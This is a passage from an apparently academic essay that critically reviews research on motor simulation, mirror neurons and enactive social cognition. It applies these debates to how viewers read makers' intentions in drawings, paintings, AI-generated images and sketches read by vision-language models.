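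In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues also measured how well people predicted whether free throws would go in. They showed films of free throws, half of them successful, to ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students with no playing experience. Each film stopped at one of ten points, from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds after the start. The ball left the thrower's hand at 781 milliseconds. Viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

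| Group | Correct | Wrong | Correct, leaving out "I don't know" | Clip length at which correct answers overtook "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.67% | 3.83% | 95% | 568 ms |
| Expert watchers | 43.83% | 16.92% | 72% | 710 ms |
| Novices | 40.42% | 10.17% | 80% | 781 ms |

The players' advantage was greatest while the ball was still in the thrower's hand, so they must have been judging from the thrower's body. Years of watching seem to have made the expert watchers more willing to commit to an answer, but they were no more accurate than the novices at any clip length.

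Aglioti and colleagues conclude that seeing without doing is not enough for excellence, but the players and expert watchers in their study differed in more than whether they played. Although the watchers saw about eight hours of basketball a week, roughly as much time as the players spent training, players see throws from the court and have a reason to guess early, because a good guess may win the rebound. The coaches among the watchers had also played, and had stopped an average of 9.4 years before the test. If past skill were what mattered, they should have done better. The result may therefore reflect current practice, which involves predicting throws as well as making them.

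A second experiment used magnetic pulses to measure how ready two muscles were to move while people watched. Both the players and the expert watchers responded more strongly to basketball than to football or a still picture. Only the players responded more strongly to throws that would miss than to throws that would go in. This difference appeared in a muscle that moves the little finger, and only in clips that ended as the ball left the hand. In the last frame of those clips, hits and misses differed only in the angle of the thrower's little finger.

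The timing does not quite support reading this result as finely detailed simulation. The pulse came 100 to 400 milliseconds before the end of the clip, before the last frame had appeared, so the players were probably reacting to earlier cues, such as the wrist. The expert watchers' motor systems responded selectively to basketball, yet the watchers predicted no better than novices, which counts against the idea that a motor response is sufficient for understanding.

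### People who cannot simulate the movement

The strong form predicts that people born without arms should have trouble understanding others who reach, wave or play a guitar, because they have never done these things with a hand themselves. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this in eight experiments with people whose upper limbs were absent or severely shortened from birth. Despite some variability, these participants perceived, anticipated, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people did.

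People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, but not if the next position would be awkward for a real joint. Researchers had treated this effect as a sign that viewers simulate the movement using their own joints. Participants without arms showed both the bias and the exception, so people can learn what arms do by looking at them.

These results rule out the strong form for familiar actions in clear view, whether it is read as a constitutive or an acquisition claim. In a patient known as J.R., the capacity declined later in life. Over three years, a disease gradually damaged the areas that control movement, and J.R. found it harder and harder to perform actions. J.R. still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

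Defenders of the strong form might say that people without arms simulate hand actions with their feet. Many of them do use their feet for things that others do by hand, and the mouth and leg areas of their brains respond when they watch hand actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this simulation would come too late to explain recognition, because the brain must already know that a hand is cutting paper before it can find the corresponding foot movement. That seems right, unless the brain recognizes actions by making a rough guess and correcting it. But direct matching was supposed to work from the movement itself, and the theory is much harder to test if any limb can stand in for any other.

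Vannuscorps and Caramazza's 2016 conclusion was slightly too broad, and they corrected it in 2023. They compared eight people born without arms, five from one of their earlier studies and three new participants, with 27 people with typical limbs. Participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that grew longer in steps. The two groups needed about the same amount of film to recognise the actions (a median of 4.3 steps for those born without arms and 4.7 for the others).

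The result changed when the films showed only 12 moving dots at an actor's main joints. Everyone watched 20 actions that depended on the arms and 20 that did not.

| Group | Arm actions recognised (median of 20) | Other actions recognised (median of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| People with typical limbs | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant had neither arms nor legs and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Nearly everyone recognised nearly all of the arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video, so the actions were familiar. The sample was small, people varied widely, and two of the original five participants had done slightly better on arm actions than on the others, relative to the comparison group. Even so, the overall pattern is what the weak form predicts.

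Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that the brain normally matches what it sees to stored descriptions of familiar actions, and uses simulation when the match fails. Silently imitating a movement could keep it in memory for longer while the observer works out what it was. They compare this to pure alexia, in which brain damage prevents people from recognising letters by sight. Some of these patients can still identify a letter by tracing its shape. The comparison may also be relevant to drawings, because a mark is an incomplete record of a movement, but whether painted marks trigger simulation in ordinary viewers would need separate testing.

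None of this shows that people with arms do without simulation in good conditions, because those born without arms may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate. Interference experiments may not settle the matter either. A busy hand or a magnetic pulse can change how well people recognise actions, but moving a limb also affects the visual areas that respond to the sight of that limb, and a pulse can spread to areas connected with its target. A drop in performance therefore need not mean that the experimenters disrupted simulation alone.

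### From the movement to the intention

The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok argued against the mirror-neuron account in a 2009 article and his 2014 book *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*. He objected that nobody had shown that monkeys use these cells to understand actions, since recording a cell while a monkey watches an action does not show whether the monkey could understand the action without it. He also pointed to patients who can no longer perform actions but still understand them, and to the many actions people understand but cannot perform. For example, a person knows what a barking dog is doing, although human motor areas respond mainly to actions that humans can perform.

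*Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons* accepts that mirror neurons are not the basis of action understanding, but objects that Hickok leaves the motor system with almost no role in perceiving actions. Later results with moving dots support this objection.

Researchers also disagree about where mirror neurons come from. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes that they form after birth because people repeatedly do and see the same action at once. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* gives the examples of dancing in time with others and being imitated by a parent. Some critics concluded from this theory that mirror neurons are a by-product of learning and have no part in understanding, but *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that cells formed by association may still contribute to understanding, just as people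 learn to read and then find reading useful.

In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed recent evidence from imaging, patients and brain stimulation. They concluded that mirror areas contribute to low-level processing of actions, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not to inferring what the actor intends. *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* reports one of the more direct tests. Stimulating a mirror area in the left frontal lobe made people worse at identifying intentions only to the extent that it made them worse at identifying the action. Brain scans during the same task showed a separate response to intentions in regions that are active when people think about other people's minds, but not in mirror areas.

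One reason to expect this division is that the same movement can serve different intentions, and simulating the movement cannot tell them apart. In Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod's example, Dr Jekyll makes an incision to cure a patient, and Mr Hyde makes the same incision because he enjoys causing pain, so an observer who simulates the incision perfectly gets the same result both times.

Defenders of simulation answer that real movements often differ slightly depending on their purpose. Some mirror neurons in monkeys fire more when a grasp leads to eating than when it leads to putting the food somewhere else, and in 2020 Jean-François Patri and colleagues found that briefly disrupting a parietal area impaired people's ability to attribute intentions to actions. So "not intentions" is probably too strong if intentions include what a hand is about to do. These are immediate intentions, though,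 and the movement itself carries evidence of them, whereas the speed of a scratch carries no comparable evidence that a hut exists.

### Seeing intentions without simulating them

Enactivists reject simulation for a different reason. In Shaun Gallagher's account of direct perception, people usually see an intention in the movement itself, as they see anger in somebody's jaw and posture, without simulation or inference. He therefore rejects an assumption that simulation theory shares with its traditional rival, on which people infer mental states from a tacit theory of how minds work. Both assume that other minds are hidden and that an observer must work out what lies behind behaviour.

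Gallagher begins his argument against simulation by observing that people who watch a friend reach for a cup rarely notice themselves imagining doing the same. Simulation theorists reply that the process is unconscious. Gallagher answers that such a process would not be simulation, because simulating means pretending or using one thing as a model for another, and neurons that fire automatically do neither. He accepts that mirror areas are active, but thinks their activity is part of perceiving the action, not a second process that starts once perception has finished.

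Part of this disagreement is about the word "simulation", which a neuroscientist could drop without changing any experiments. The word "direct" is also unclear, because seeing a friend's annoyance may feel immediate and still depend on a great deal of processing, as reading a familiar word does. The results from people born without arms support Gallagher in one respect, since these people recognized ordinary actions quickly and did not depend on simulating them. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza explain this recognition by stored descriptions of actions, a kind of inner representation that many enactivists want to avoid.

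Direct perception is most convincing for intentions that a body expresses while somebody is looking. It does little to distinguish Jekyll from Hyde if their hands move identically, and Gallagher accepts that harder cases draw on the surrounding situation and stories about what people do and why. The walker who sees the arrow on the rock has the surroundings and perhaps some stories, but can't see the face, posture or hand movements of whoever left it.

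### Making sense of things together

Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo think that even direct perception theory focuses too much on the observer. In a 2007 paper, they argued that most research on social understanding treats people as spectators, although people spend much of their lives taking part in interactions. Their alternative, participatory sense-making, extends the enactive idea of sense-making from one agent to several. When two people interact, each one's sense-making affects the other's, and together they may make sense of something that neither could alone.

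De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that an interaction can be autonomous, in the sense that it sustains itself, as long as the participants remain independent agents. They illustrate this with two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step to the other side. Each wants to get past, but for a few seconds their efforts to end the encounter keep it going. If one person carried the other down the corridor, they would no longer count as interacting.

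Early evidence came from infants. *Using minimal human-computer interfaces for studying the interactive development of social awareness* describes an experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen in which a mother and baby saw each other over live video. When the experimenters replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the session, she smiled and spoke as before, but no longer in response to the baby. Babies reacted to the change, so they are sensitive to whether someone is responding to them. This does not settle the theoretical dispute, because a baby might notice the difference by forming expectations that turn out to be wrong.

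### Two people on an invisible line

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart stripped this idea down to almost nothing in an experiment that they published in 2009. Two people who could not see each other each used a mouse to slide a small sensor left or right along an invisible line. When a person's sensor met an object, he or she felt a touch, which was either on or off and always the same. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* describes the three things each person could meet:

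- The partner's sensor. When the two sensors met, both people felt a touch.
- A moving lure, which followed the partner's sensor at a fixed distance, as if on a rigid rod. It copied every movement the partner made, but the partner felt nothing when somebody touched it.
- A fixed lure, which stayed in one place.

The pairs had three five-minute sessions and clicked whenever they thought they had met the other person. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* explains that the difficulty is telling the partner from the moving lure, because both move and feel the same.

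About 66% of the clicks were on the partner, 23% on the moving lure and 11% on the fixed one. These percentages depend partly on how often people touched each object, so they don't by themselves show that people recognised their partner well.

| Object | Share of touches | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Moving lure | 15% | 23% | 1.5 |
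| Fixed lure | 33% | 11% | 0.3 |

The last column divides the second figure in each row by the first. A touch from the fixed lure seldom led to a click, so people could tell that it was not a person, presumably because they could go back and find it where they had left it. A touch from the partner was no more likely to lead to a click than a touch from the moving lure, so people clicked on their partners more often than on the moving lure because they met them more often.

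They met so often because of how they both searched. Someone who feels a touch tends to turn back to find out what it was. If Anna crosses Ben's sensor, both feel it and turn back, so they cross again and may keep crossing for some time. If Anna crosses Ben's lure, only Anna turns back. Ben has felt nothing, so he continues his search, and the lure moves away with him. *Multi-Scale Coordination of Distinctive Movement Patterns During Embodied Interaction* describes contact with the lure as one-way coupling, and the contact ends because nothing keeps Ben there. Anna and Ben together can therefore distinguish partner from lure through their searching, although neither can do so from a single touch.

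De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher took this as a case in which interaction is part of social cognition, not merely a condition that helps it. The pairs' success is hard to explain by looking at one person's judgement, but it does not follow that the interaction is part of their cognition. Each person follows a simple rule, which is to turn back after a touch and click on something that moves and keeps returning. The rule works because of how the other person behaves, so a critic can treat the partner as an unusually helpful part of the environment. Adams and Aizawa's objection about causal coupling applies here too, and adding a second person to the loop does not answer it.

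One might also doubt that participants in the experiment recognise each other. If they respond to a touch from the lure as they do to a touch from the partner, perhaps they detect only movement, and click on each other more often because their interaction keeps bringing them back into contact. A program that turned back when touched would presumably attract many clicks too.

Later versions of the experiment bear on this doubt. In 2014 Tom Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami asked pairs to cooperate, allowed each person one click per trial, and had them rate how clearly they had felt the other's presence. *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* describes the setup, in which each person had a trackball under one hand and a small vibrating motor in the other, and trials lasted 60 seconds. Correct clicks and the clearest sense of the other's presence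 tended to occur when both partners adjusted to each other. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, from 2020, reports that people had a clearer sense of the other when both had identified each other, but not when only one of them had.

That result is the most interesting one for the enactive view because it concerns what each person experiences as well as where the clicks fall. But it is a correlation. A long, steady exchange gives both people more evidence, which could produce two correct clicks and two clear impressions even if the other person's recognition added nothing. To test this, experimenters would have to keep the touches one person receives the same and vary only whether the partner recognises that person.

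### When the maker has gone

Perceptual crossing works because the other person turns back in response to contact. The person who scratched the arrow can't feel the walker run her finger along the groove, and so won't respond. The walker is in the same position as Anna when she meets the moving lure, because each has found a record of someone's movements but gets no response from that person. A finished drawing or tool provides even less information than the lure because it no longer moves.

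The task in these experiments was also much simpler than hers. Anna and Ben only had to find out whether somebody was there, not what the other was making or wanted to tell them. Two people who can talk could settle such questions by interacting. For example, a walker who met the maker at the fork would ask where the path goes.

An enactivist can say that people learn to read marks by first dealing with each other face to face, as a child learns what pointing is for by pointing at things with a parent. This is plausible, but it makes interaction only part of the history of understanding, and the constitutive claim was stronger than that. De Jaegher and Di Paolo could instead treat the arrow as one turn in a very slow exchange, in which the maker anticipated a reader and the walker answers by turning left. However, the maker can no longer correct her if she misreads it, and the result on the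 invisible line depended on mutual adjustment. If she reads the arrow correctly, she must be relying on something she brought with her in place of the maker's reply.

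## Reading a maker's intentions in drawings and paintings

The walker can't question whoever scratched the arrow, but she has probably drawn and scratched things herself, and that experience may help her understand the mark. Pictures are well suited to testing this idea because a drawing preserves many of its maker's movements and usually also depicts something or carries a message. Researchers can therefore ask how much understanding the movements helps a viewer understand the picture's subject or message.

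### The gesture in the mark

Most of the research starts from a proposal by an art historian and a neuroscientist, Freedberg and Gallese (2007), in *Motion, emotion and empathy in esthetic experience*. They distinguish a bodily response to what a work shows from a bodily response to how the artist made it. Viewers of Michelangelo's unfinished *Prisoners*, which seem to be struggling out of the marble, may feel tension in the muscles that the figures are straining. Only the second kind of response bears on the maker's motor intentions. Viewers of Jackson Pollock's dripped paintings and Lucio Fontana's slashed canvases often report a sense of the artist's movements, although the works show no body to imitate.

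Freedberg and Gallese use motor simulation to explain how viewers read a maker's intentions. A brushstroke or a cut is the visible trace of a goal-directed movement, and they propose that seeing it activates the viewer's motor program for the gesture that seems to have produced it. They think this process is automatic and universal, though they accept that history and culture also affect how people respond to art.

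Freedberg and Gallese acknowledged that nobody had yet published an experiment on marks in art, so they argued from handwriting. Marieke Longcamp and her colleagues had found that looking at letters activated a premotor area that was also active when people wrote them. This area was on the left in right-handed people and on the right in left-handed people. In another study, a brain rhythm of about 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex weakened when people moved their hands and when they looked at letters, more so for handwritten letters than for typed ones. Freedberg and Gallese predicted similar results for works by Fontana and Pollock.

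Findings about letters may not apply to art. Literate adults have written every letter thousands of times, so seeing one may bring back the movement by association, but hardly anyone has slashed a canvas. If motor responses depend on practice, as the results from dancers suggest, they should be weak for an artist's unusual gesture.

### Brain responses to cuts and brushstrokes

*Abstract art and cortical motor activation* (Umiltà, Berchio and colleagues, 2012) tested the prediction with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Fourteen people looked at black-and-white images of three Fontana canvases, which had one, two and three cuts. They also saw altered versions in which lines of the same length and thickness replaced the cuts. Each image appeared 15 times, for one second at a time.

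The experimenters measured the mu rhythm, an 8 to 14 Hz rhythm that weakens when people move or watch others move. It fell significantly below its resting level only when people looked at the real cuts, and the difference between cuts and lines was also significant. A rhythm in the same range at the back of the head, which reflects visual processing, did not differ between the two. The experimenters also recorded from hand and arm muscles in a separate group of 12 people and found no response to either kind of image.

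The control images are the weak point. De Preester and Tsakiris (2014), in *Sensitivity to Differences in the Motor Origin of Drawings*, point out that the lines replacing the cuts did not reproduce their changing width. The replacement therefore changed the shapes as well as removing the signs of a gesture. Viewers also liked the originals more and were far more likely to think they were real works of art, so they may simply have found them more interesting.

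The result also doesn't match the earlier handwriting research, which found an effect in a rhythm of about 20 Hz. Umiltà and colleagues found no change between 18 and 24 Hz. They cite studies that link the slower mu rhythm to activity in premotor areas, which is a reasonable defence, but their experiment did not reproduce the result behind the prediction.

Half of the viewers already knew Fontana's work, and their mu rhythm responded much like that of the others. Umiltà and colleagues take this as evidence that people weren't just imagining an artist whose method they knew. But each group had only seven people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. And even someone who has never heard of Fontana can guess that a slit in a canvas was made with a blade.

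The second EEG experiment used work by the American painter Franz Kline, whose black brushstrokes have drips and ragged edges. In *ERP Modulation during Observation of Abstract Paintings by Franz Kline*, Sbriscia-Fioretti, Berchio and colleagues (2013) recruited 21 people and analysed data from 19. They compared responses to three paintings with responses to versions in which dense black stripes replaced the brushstrokes. Between 260 and 328 milliseconds after an image appeared, electrodes over the front and centre of the head recorded a larger negative voltage for the real paintings. They traced the difference to motor and premotor areas and to areas associated with reward and judgement.

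They had chosen that time window by comparing responses to the two kinds of image across the whole recording and finding where they differed, and then tested for the same difference within the window. Such a test is very likely to find a difference even if the original one was partly chance. The location of the activity is also puzzling. Most of the active movement areas were on the right side of the brain, which mainly controls the left hand, although all the viewers were right-handed. In Longcamp's right-handed participants, letters had activated the left side.

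Sbriscia-Fioretti and colleagues accept that their results allow more than one interpretation and that three paintings by one artist are weak evidence about abstract art in general. The Fontana and Kline experiments share four authors, including Freedberg and Gallese, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Together, the experiments give some reason to think that the brain responds differently to gestural marks than to tidied-up versions of them. Neither was designed to test whether viewers simulate the particular gesture that the artist made.

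### Arm movements and muscle responses

If looking at a brushstroke prepares viewers to make the same movement, they should find that movement easier. *Motion and empathy in the observation of visual art* (Taylor) describes experiments in which people moved an arm left or right, as if painting a horizontal stroke, while looking at paintings with broad horizontal brushstrokes. *Uncovering the connection between artist and audience* (Taylor, Witt and Grimaldi, 2012) reports five experiments that developed this work. People responded faster when their movement matched the direction of the brushstrokes, even though the paintings were irrelevant to their task.

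This effect is more specific than a change in a brain rhythm because it depends on the direction of the stroke. However, a printed arrow can also speed up responses in the direction it points, without viewers needing to simulate how it was made. A brushstroke that thins towards one end may work in the same way. Comparing brushstrokes with printed wedges that taper just as much but show no sign of a brush could test this.

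Finisguerra, Ticini and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating embodiment and emotional reactivity in motor responses to artworks*, analysed muscle responses from 24 people with little experience of art. These people viewed 40 canvases painted in visible strokes (more than half by van Gogh), 40 pointillist canvases painted in dots, and 40 photographs of gardens. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made two muscles twitch, one that extends the wrist and one that moves the index finger. The experimenters also recorded from these muscles while four other people painted in both styles. The wrist muscle worked harder for strokes and the finger muscle for dots.

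The pulse came either 150 or 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Finisguerra and colleagues expected an emotional reaction to come early and affect both muscles, and a simulation of the painter's movement to come later and affect only the relevant muscle. This is how the wrist muscle's response differed from its response to gardens:

| Style of canvas | Pulse at 150 ms | Pulse at 300 ms |
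|---|---|---|
| Brushstroke | −2.4% | +3.4% |
| Pointillist | +1.6% | −2.2% |

At the later time, the response to brushstroke canvases was significantly larger than the response to pointillist ones. It was also 3.4% larger than the response to gardens, but this is weaker evidence by itself because the standard error is about 2.1 points. Finisguerra and colleagues predicted that the finger muscle would respond more to the dots, but it showed no significant effect. They suggest that this muscle mainly holds the brush and does little to produce the dot. That may be true, but they offered this explanation only after half of their prediction had failed.

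A different team ran this experiment, using far more paintings than the EEG studies did. Its main limitation is that every viewer had a painting lesson first. Each filled ten sheets with dots, holding the brush between finger and thumb, and ten with strokes, holding it in the whole hand. Finisguerra and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result. The viewers had just learned to connect one style with a particular use of the wrist, and the muscle response may reflect that lesson. The result therefore suggests that people who know how to make a mark can draw on that knowledge when they see one, but it doesn't show that untrained gallery visitors do the same.

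### Telling a hand from a machine

The EEG and magnetic-stimulation experiments measured bodily responses, not whether viewers could tell how the artist had moved. De Preester and Tsakiris came closer to measuring understanding. A robot drew 20 abstract drawings with an artist's pen, and two people copied them by hand. One was a sculptor with a fluid style, and the other was a computer artist whose drawing looked rather mechanical. Twelve people with no art training then judged whether each drawing came from a human or a robot, and they were right 70% of the time.

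Six of the 20 designs contained large circular curves, which a hand can't draw smoothly by turning at the wrist. The other 14 contained only subtle clues.

| Who made the drawing | Correct, with large curves | Correct, subtle clues only |
|---|---|---|
| Sculptor | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| Computer artist | 77.7% | 64.3% |
| Robot | 87.5% | 56.7% |

Viewers could tell the human drawings from the robot's, but not very well. They answered "human" for about 72% of the human drawings and 43% of the robot's. Comparing these rates is fairer than looking only at the scores for human drawings, which are inflated because viewers tended to answer "human" when the clues were subtle.

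De Preester and Tsakiris suggest that viewers understood the sculptor's lines partly through their own motor systems. However, the experimenters did not record motor activity, and the drawings also differed visibly. When the robot repeated an element within a drawing, for example, the repeats were identical in size and form. The people were also copying while the robot was not, which could have affected their lines. People born without arms, who had trouble recognising arm actions from moving dots alone, would make a useful comparison group. If they had similar difficulty with these drawings, that would suggest that experience of drawing by hand matters.

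The philosopher Alessandro Pignocchi defends a more modest view about drawing in particular. He looks for cases in which recovering the artist's intentions is part of perceiving the drawing and can't be explained by conscious knowledge. A visitor who reads on a gallery label that the artist worked quickly may look at the drawing differently, but that would be an effect of such knowledge. Pignocchi argues that the process that recovers the draughtsman's intentional actions depends on how the viewer's own motor system works.

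In 1983 Jennifer Freyd showed that people can tell in which direction somebody drew a line. Günther Knoblich and his colleagues found that people's predictions about handwriting strokes depended on whether they had written the strokes themselves. This fits Pignocchi's view, since viewers who relied only on general visual rules would have no reason to do better with their own writing. But people also see their own writing more often than most other people's, and this familiarity could explain the difference. Pignocchi's view does not require the constitutive claim, because a viewer's motor system could shape how she learns to see lines without being active every time she looks at one.

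### Whether simulation is part of appreciating art

Freedberg and Gallese called simulation a crucial element of aesthetic response. Casati and Pignocchi (2007) disputed this the same year in *Mirror and canonical neurons are not constitutive of aesthetic response*, arguing that the motor response is neither sufficient nor necessary for an aesthetic one. (Canonical neurons respond both when a monkey grasps an object and when it merely sees an object it could grasp.) Ordinary handwriting produces the same kind of motor response as a Pollock, but people don't consider it art on that basis. People can also appreciate a purely conceptual artwork aesthetically, even though it is unlikely to produce the motor response at all. Casati and Pignocchi also objected that Freedberg and Gallese had chosen famous works, mostly gory ones, when a real wound would have much the same effect on a viewer as a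 painted one.

Casati and Pignocchi still allowed motor responses some role. They suggested that a draughtsman's style depends partly on how the hand moves, and that simulation may help viewers to recognise when one draughtsman has influenced another. If so, people who draw should be better at spotting such influences. This hypothesis is more useful than the original one because it gives simulation a specific function and makes a prediction that could be proved wrong.

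Gallese and Freedberg (2007) defended their position in *Mirror and canonical neurons are crucial elements in esthetic response*. Something can be crucial to many aesthetic responses without being enough to produce one or being present in all of them, so handwriting and conceptual art don't refute the claim. But read this way, the claim no longer explains what makes a response aesthetic. In the Fontana study five years later, Freedberg, Gallese and their co-authors said explicitly that motor activation need not be a necessary component of aesthetic ranking, which concedes most of what Casati and Pignocchi had asked for.

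*From abstract painting to action painting* (2025) raises the objection again. It cites evidence that scribbles also trigger simulation, so the effect cannot depend, as the Kline study had suggested, on an artist's special ability to emphasise brushstrokes. It also points out that people respond more strongly to an action when the context reveals the actor's purpose. If the same is true of marks, what viewers know about a painting may influence the motor response that was supposed to come before such knowledge.

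The evidence on whether simulation makes people like a painting more is mixed. In *Enhancing aesthetic appreciation by priming canvases with actions that match the artist's painting style*, Ticini, Rachman and colleagues (2014) showed people pictures of hand actions before showing them pointillist canvases. People liked the canvases more when the action matched the way the artist had painted. In a later experiment, people moved their arms while looking at paintings, instead of seeing pictures of actions first. *Enhanced Associations With Actions of the Artist Influence Gaze Behaviour* (2020) reports that whether their movements matched the artist's made no difference to their ratings or to where they looked. Because the methods differ, this isn't a direct failure to replicate, but it suggests that any effect is fragile.

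In the magnetic-stimulation study, people whose wrist muscle responded more to brushstroke canvases liked those canvases less. The correlation was −0.46, after the experimenters excluded two of the 24 people as outliers. People who said they readily take other people's perspectives also had weaker muscle responses, and they liked the canvases more. These results are surprising if simulation is a form of empathy that makes art enjoyable. Finisguerra and colleagues propose that the attempt to simulate is what matters, and that both a good match with the artist's movement and a striking mismatch can heighten the experience, but almost any correlation would fit that account.

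### From the stroke to the message

Suppose that the simulation hypothesis is right about strokes. To get from there to the maker's message, a viewer would need something like this argument:

1. The mark preserves enough of the movement for a viewer to recover it.
2. The viewer recovers the movement by simulating it.
3. The movement reveals the motor intention, such as to draw a shallow curve quickly from left to right.
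4. The motor intention reveals what the maker wanted the curve to depict.
5. What the curve depicts reveals what the maker wanted to tell the viewer.

The first premise is true of many pen drawings, but less true of oil paintings in which later layers hide earlier ones. The experiments give limited support to the second. The third seems reasonable as long as the motor intention includes only what the maker was trying to do with the hand.

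The fourth premise is false. A shallow curve can be a smile if there are two dots above it, or the hull of a boat if there is a mast. The maker's hand may move identically in both cases, so a viewer who simulated the stroke perfectly would still not know which it was. She can usually tell from the rest of the drawing, because she recognises a face or a boat. She could recognise either equally well in a mosaic, where nobody drew the curve as a single stroke.

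A defender might reply that people draw a smile a little differently from a hull, just as they may reach for food differently depending on what they will do next. Experimenters could test this by cutting the curves out of the drawings and asking viewers which was which. If viewers succeeded, the movement would be some evidence of what the curve depicts. But they would still be choosing between two given options, which a viewer who finds a single curve on a wall doesn't have.

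The fifth premise fails too. A picture of a dog on a gate may warn visitors that there is a dog, forbid them to bring one, or advertise a kennel. People can agree that it depicts a dog and still disagree about the message. Prehistoric cave paintings are an extreme case, since visitors recognise the bison at once but nobody knows for certain why the paintings were made.

### What makes an interpretation correct

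In an influential account, the philosopher Richard Wollheim held that the maker's intention sets the standard for what viewers can correctly see in a picture. He called the experience of looking at a picture "seeing-in", because the viewer is aware of a marked surface and at the same time sees something in it. People also see things in clouds, but no one is wrong to see a camel where someone else sees a face. A film fan might look at Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII and see Charles Laughton, who played the king in 1933, but the portrait is of Henry because Holbein meant to paint him.

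Wollheim also requires the maker's intention to succeed, meaning that a viewer with the right knowledge can see in the picture what the maker intended. If I scribble on a napkin and announce that it is a map of Norway, it does not depict Norway unless such a viewer can see Norway in it.

On this account, the walker can interpret the scratched arrow correctly or incorrectly, but the frost crack on the rock, like the cloud, has no correct interpretation. Her interpretation of the arrow is correct if it matches what the maker intended the mark to show. Her best evidence of that intention is where the mark is and what people usually scratch on rocks at a fork.

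An artist's intention can set the standard of correctness even if viewers don't consult it. Most people identify Henry from a label or from other portraits they have seen, and know nothing about Holbein's state of mind. This weakens a common objection to Wollheim, that we can't know the intentions of dead artists. If we can't, viewers won't always know whether they are right, but there may still be a right answer. A critic could still argue that public conventions set the standard instead. That seems plausible for a road sign, which means the same thing whatever its designer was thinking, but less plausible for a child's drawing that only the child can explain.

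Alva Noë suggested in his 2004 book that a picture and the scene it depicts call on some of the same sensorimotor skills. A painted tomato has the outline that a real one would have from a particular position, but when the viewer leans to one side, no more of the tomato comes into view, and the canvas changes in appearance as any flat object would. This is a good explanation of how someone can see a tomato in paint while knowing that there isn't one, and it doesn't require her to know how the painter's hand moved. But it can't explain why a portrait of Henry VIII is of Henry and not of Charles Laughton, the actor who played him. If Laughton looked enough like Henry, the same outlines and skills would fit both men.

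Noë's later book *Strange Tools* (2015) puts more weight on what people do with pictures. He treats pictures as tools for showing things, and says people understand them as part of a shared practice. The same photograph of a house can help sell the house or remind a family of their childhood, and a viewer who doesn't know how it is being used may miss the point. This account comes much closer to communicative intention, but it now relies on social practice, and the viewer's mastery of how things look as she moves is only part of the explanation.

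### An image that no hand drew

Many image generators, which are AI systems that produce pictures from written requests, start with random noise and adjust the whole image in repeated steps until it fits the request. If someone asks one of them for an abstract painting in broad black brushstrokes and gets a convincing one, with drips and bristle marks, there was still no first stroke, and the strokes don't record the direction of a moving hand.

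According to the simulation hypothesis, the visible marks trigger the motor response. A viewer should therefore respond to this image much as she would to a Kline, and may have the same sense of an arm sweeping across the canvas. No arm made these marks, so she is not recovering a motor intention. Her response shows only that the marks look as if somebody made them. The same is true of her response to a real Kline, though there her impression may happen to be correct.

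Generated images could also provide the control that the EEG experiments lacked. The experimenters replaced Fontana's cuts and Kline's brushstrokes with lines and stripes, which removed the visual detail, whereas a generated image can keep the uneven widths and the drips. If viewers who didn't know the images' origins responded equally to the originals and the generated images, this would show that appearance is enough to produce the response. If they responded less to the generated ones, they might be noticing subtle faults in the marks. Experimenters could then tell some viewers how each image was made to find out whether knowing this changes their response. The robot study can't answer these questions, because the robot did move a pen across paper.

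Someone can have intentions for a picture even if no gesture produced it. Suppose a woman asks for a picture of her grandmother's farmhouse, chooses one of the four results and sends it to her brother with the caption "Gran's house". She intends him to see the house in the picture, and he can if it looks enough like the house. On Wollheim's account, there is a fairly good case that the picture depicts the house, much as an illustration might if the illustrator had worked from a description. She also has a message for her brother, perhaps that she misses the place, and he can understand it without thinking about brushstrokes.

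The three results she rejected are harder to classify. They came from the same request, but she never offered them to anyone as pictures of the house. Wollheim allowed that what was in front of the camera helps to determine what a photograph is of, but the farmhouse played no direct part in producing these images. Unlike a cloud, they do have some connection with her intention, through the request. It seems best to say that her request sets a standard and that she rejected these images because they failed to meet it.

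### A model that reads a sketch

A vision-language model is an LLM that takes images as well as text. When it receives a photograph of a human sketch and correctly answers "a cat", it has identified what the sketch depicts without having drawn anything by hand. The answer may also meet Wollheim's standard. In many drawing games, one player gets a word and has to draw it, so the word records what the player meant the sketch to show. If a model reliably names the word, including for sketches unlike those in its training data, then identifying what somebody meant to depict does not require having hands. Only the weaker form of the acquisition claim would still hold, since people with bodies made the drawings and captions that the model learned from.

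That result would not show whether the model can work out how the hand moved. To test this, an experimenter could record people's pen movements, show the model only the finished sketches, and ask it for the order and direction of the strokes. The answers could be checked against the recordings, and people could attempt the same task for comparison. A model might do well by learning regularities, such as the direction in which most people draw a circle. Its success would still be real, since human viewers may rely on similar regularities.

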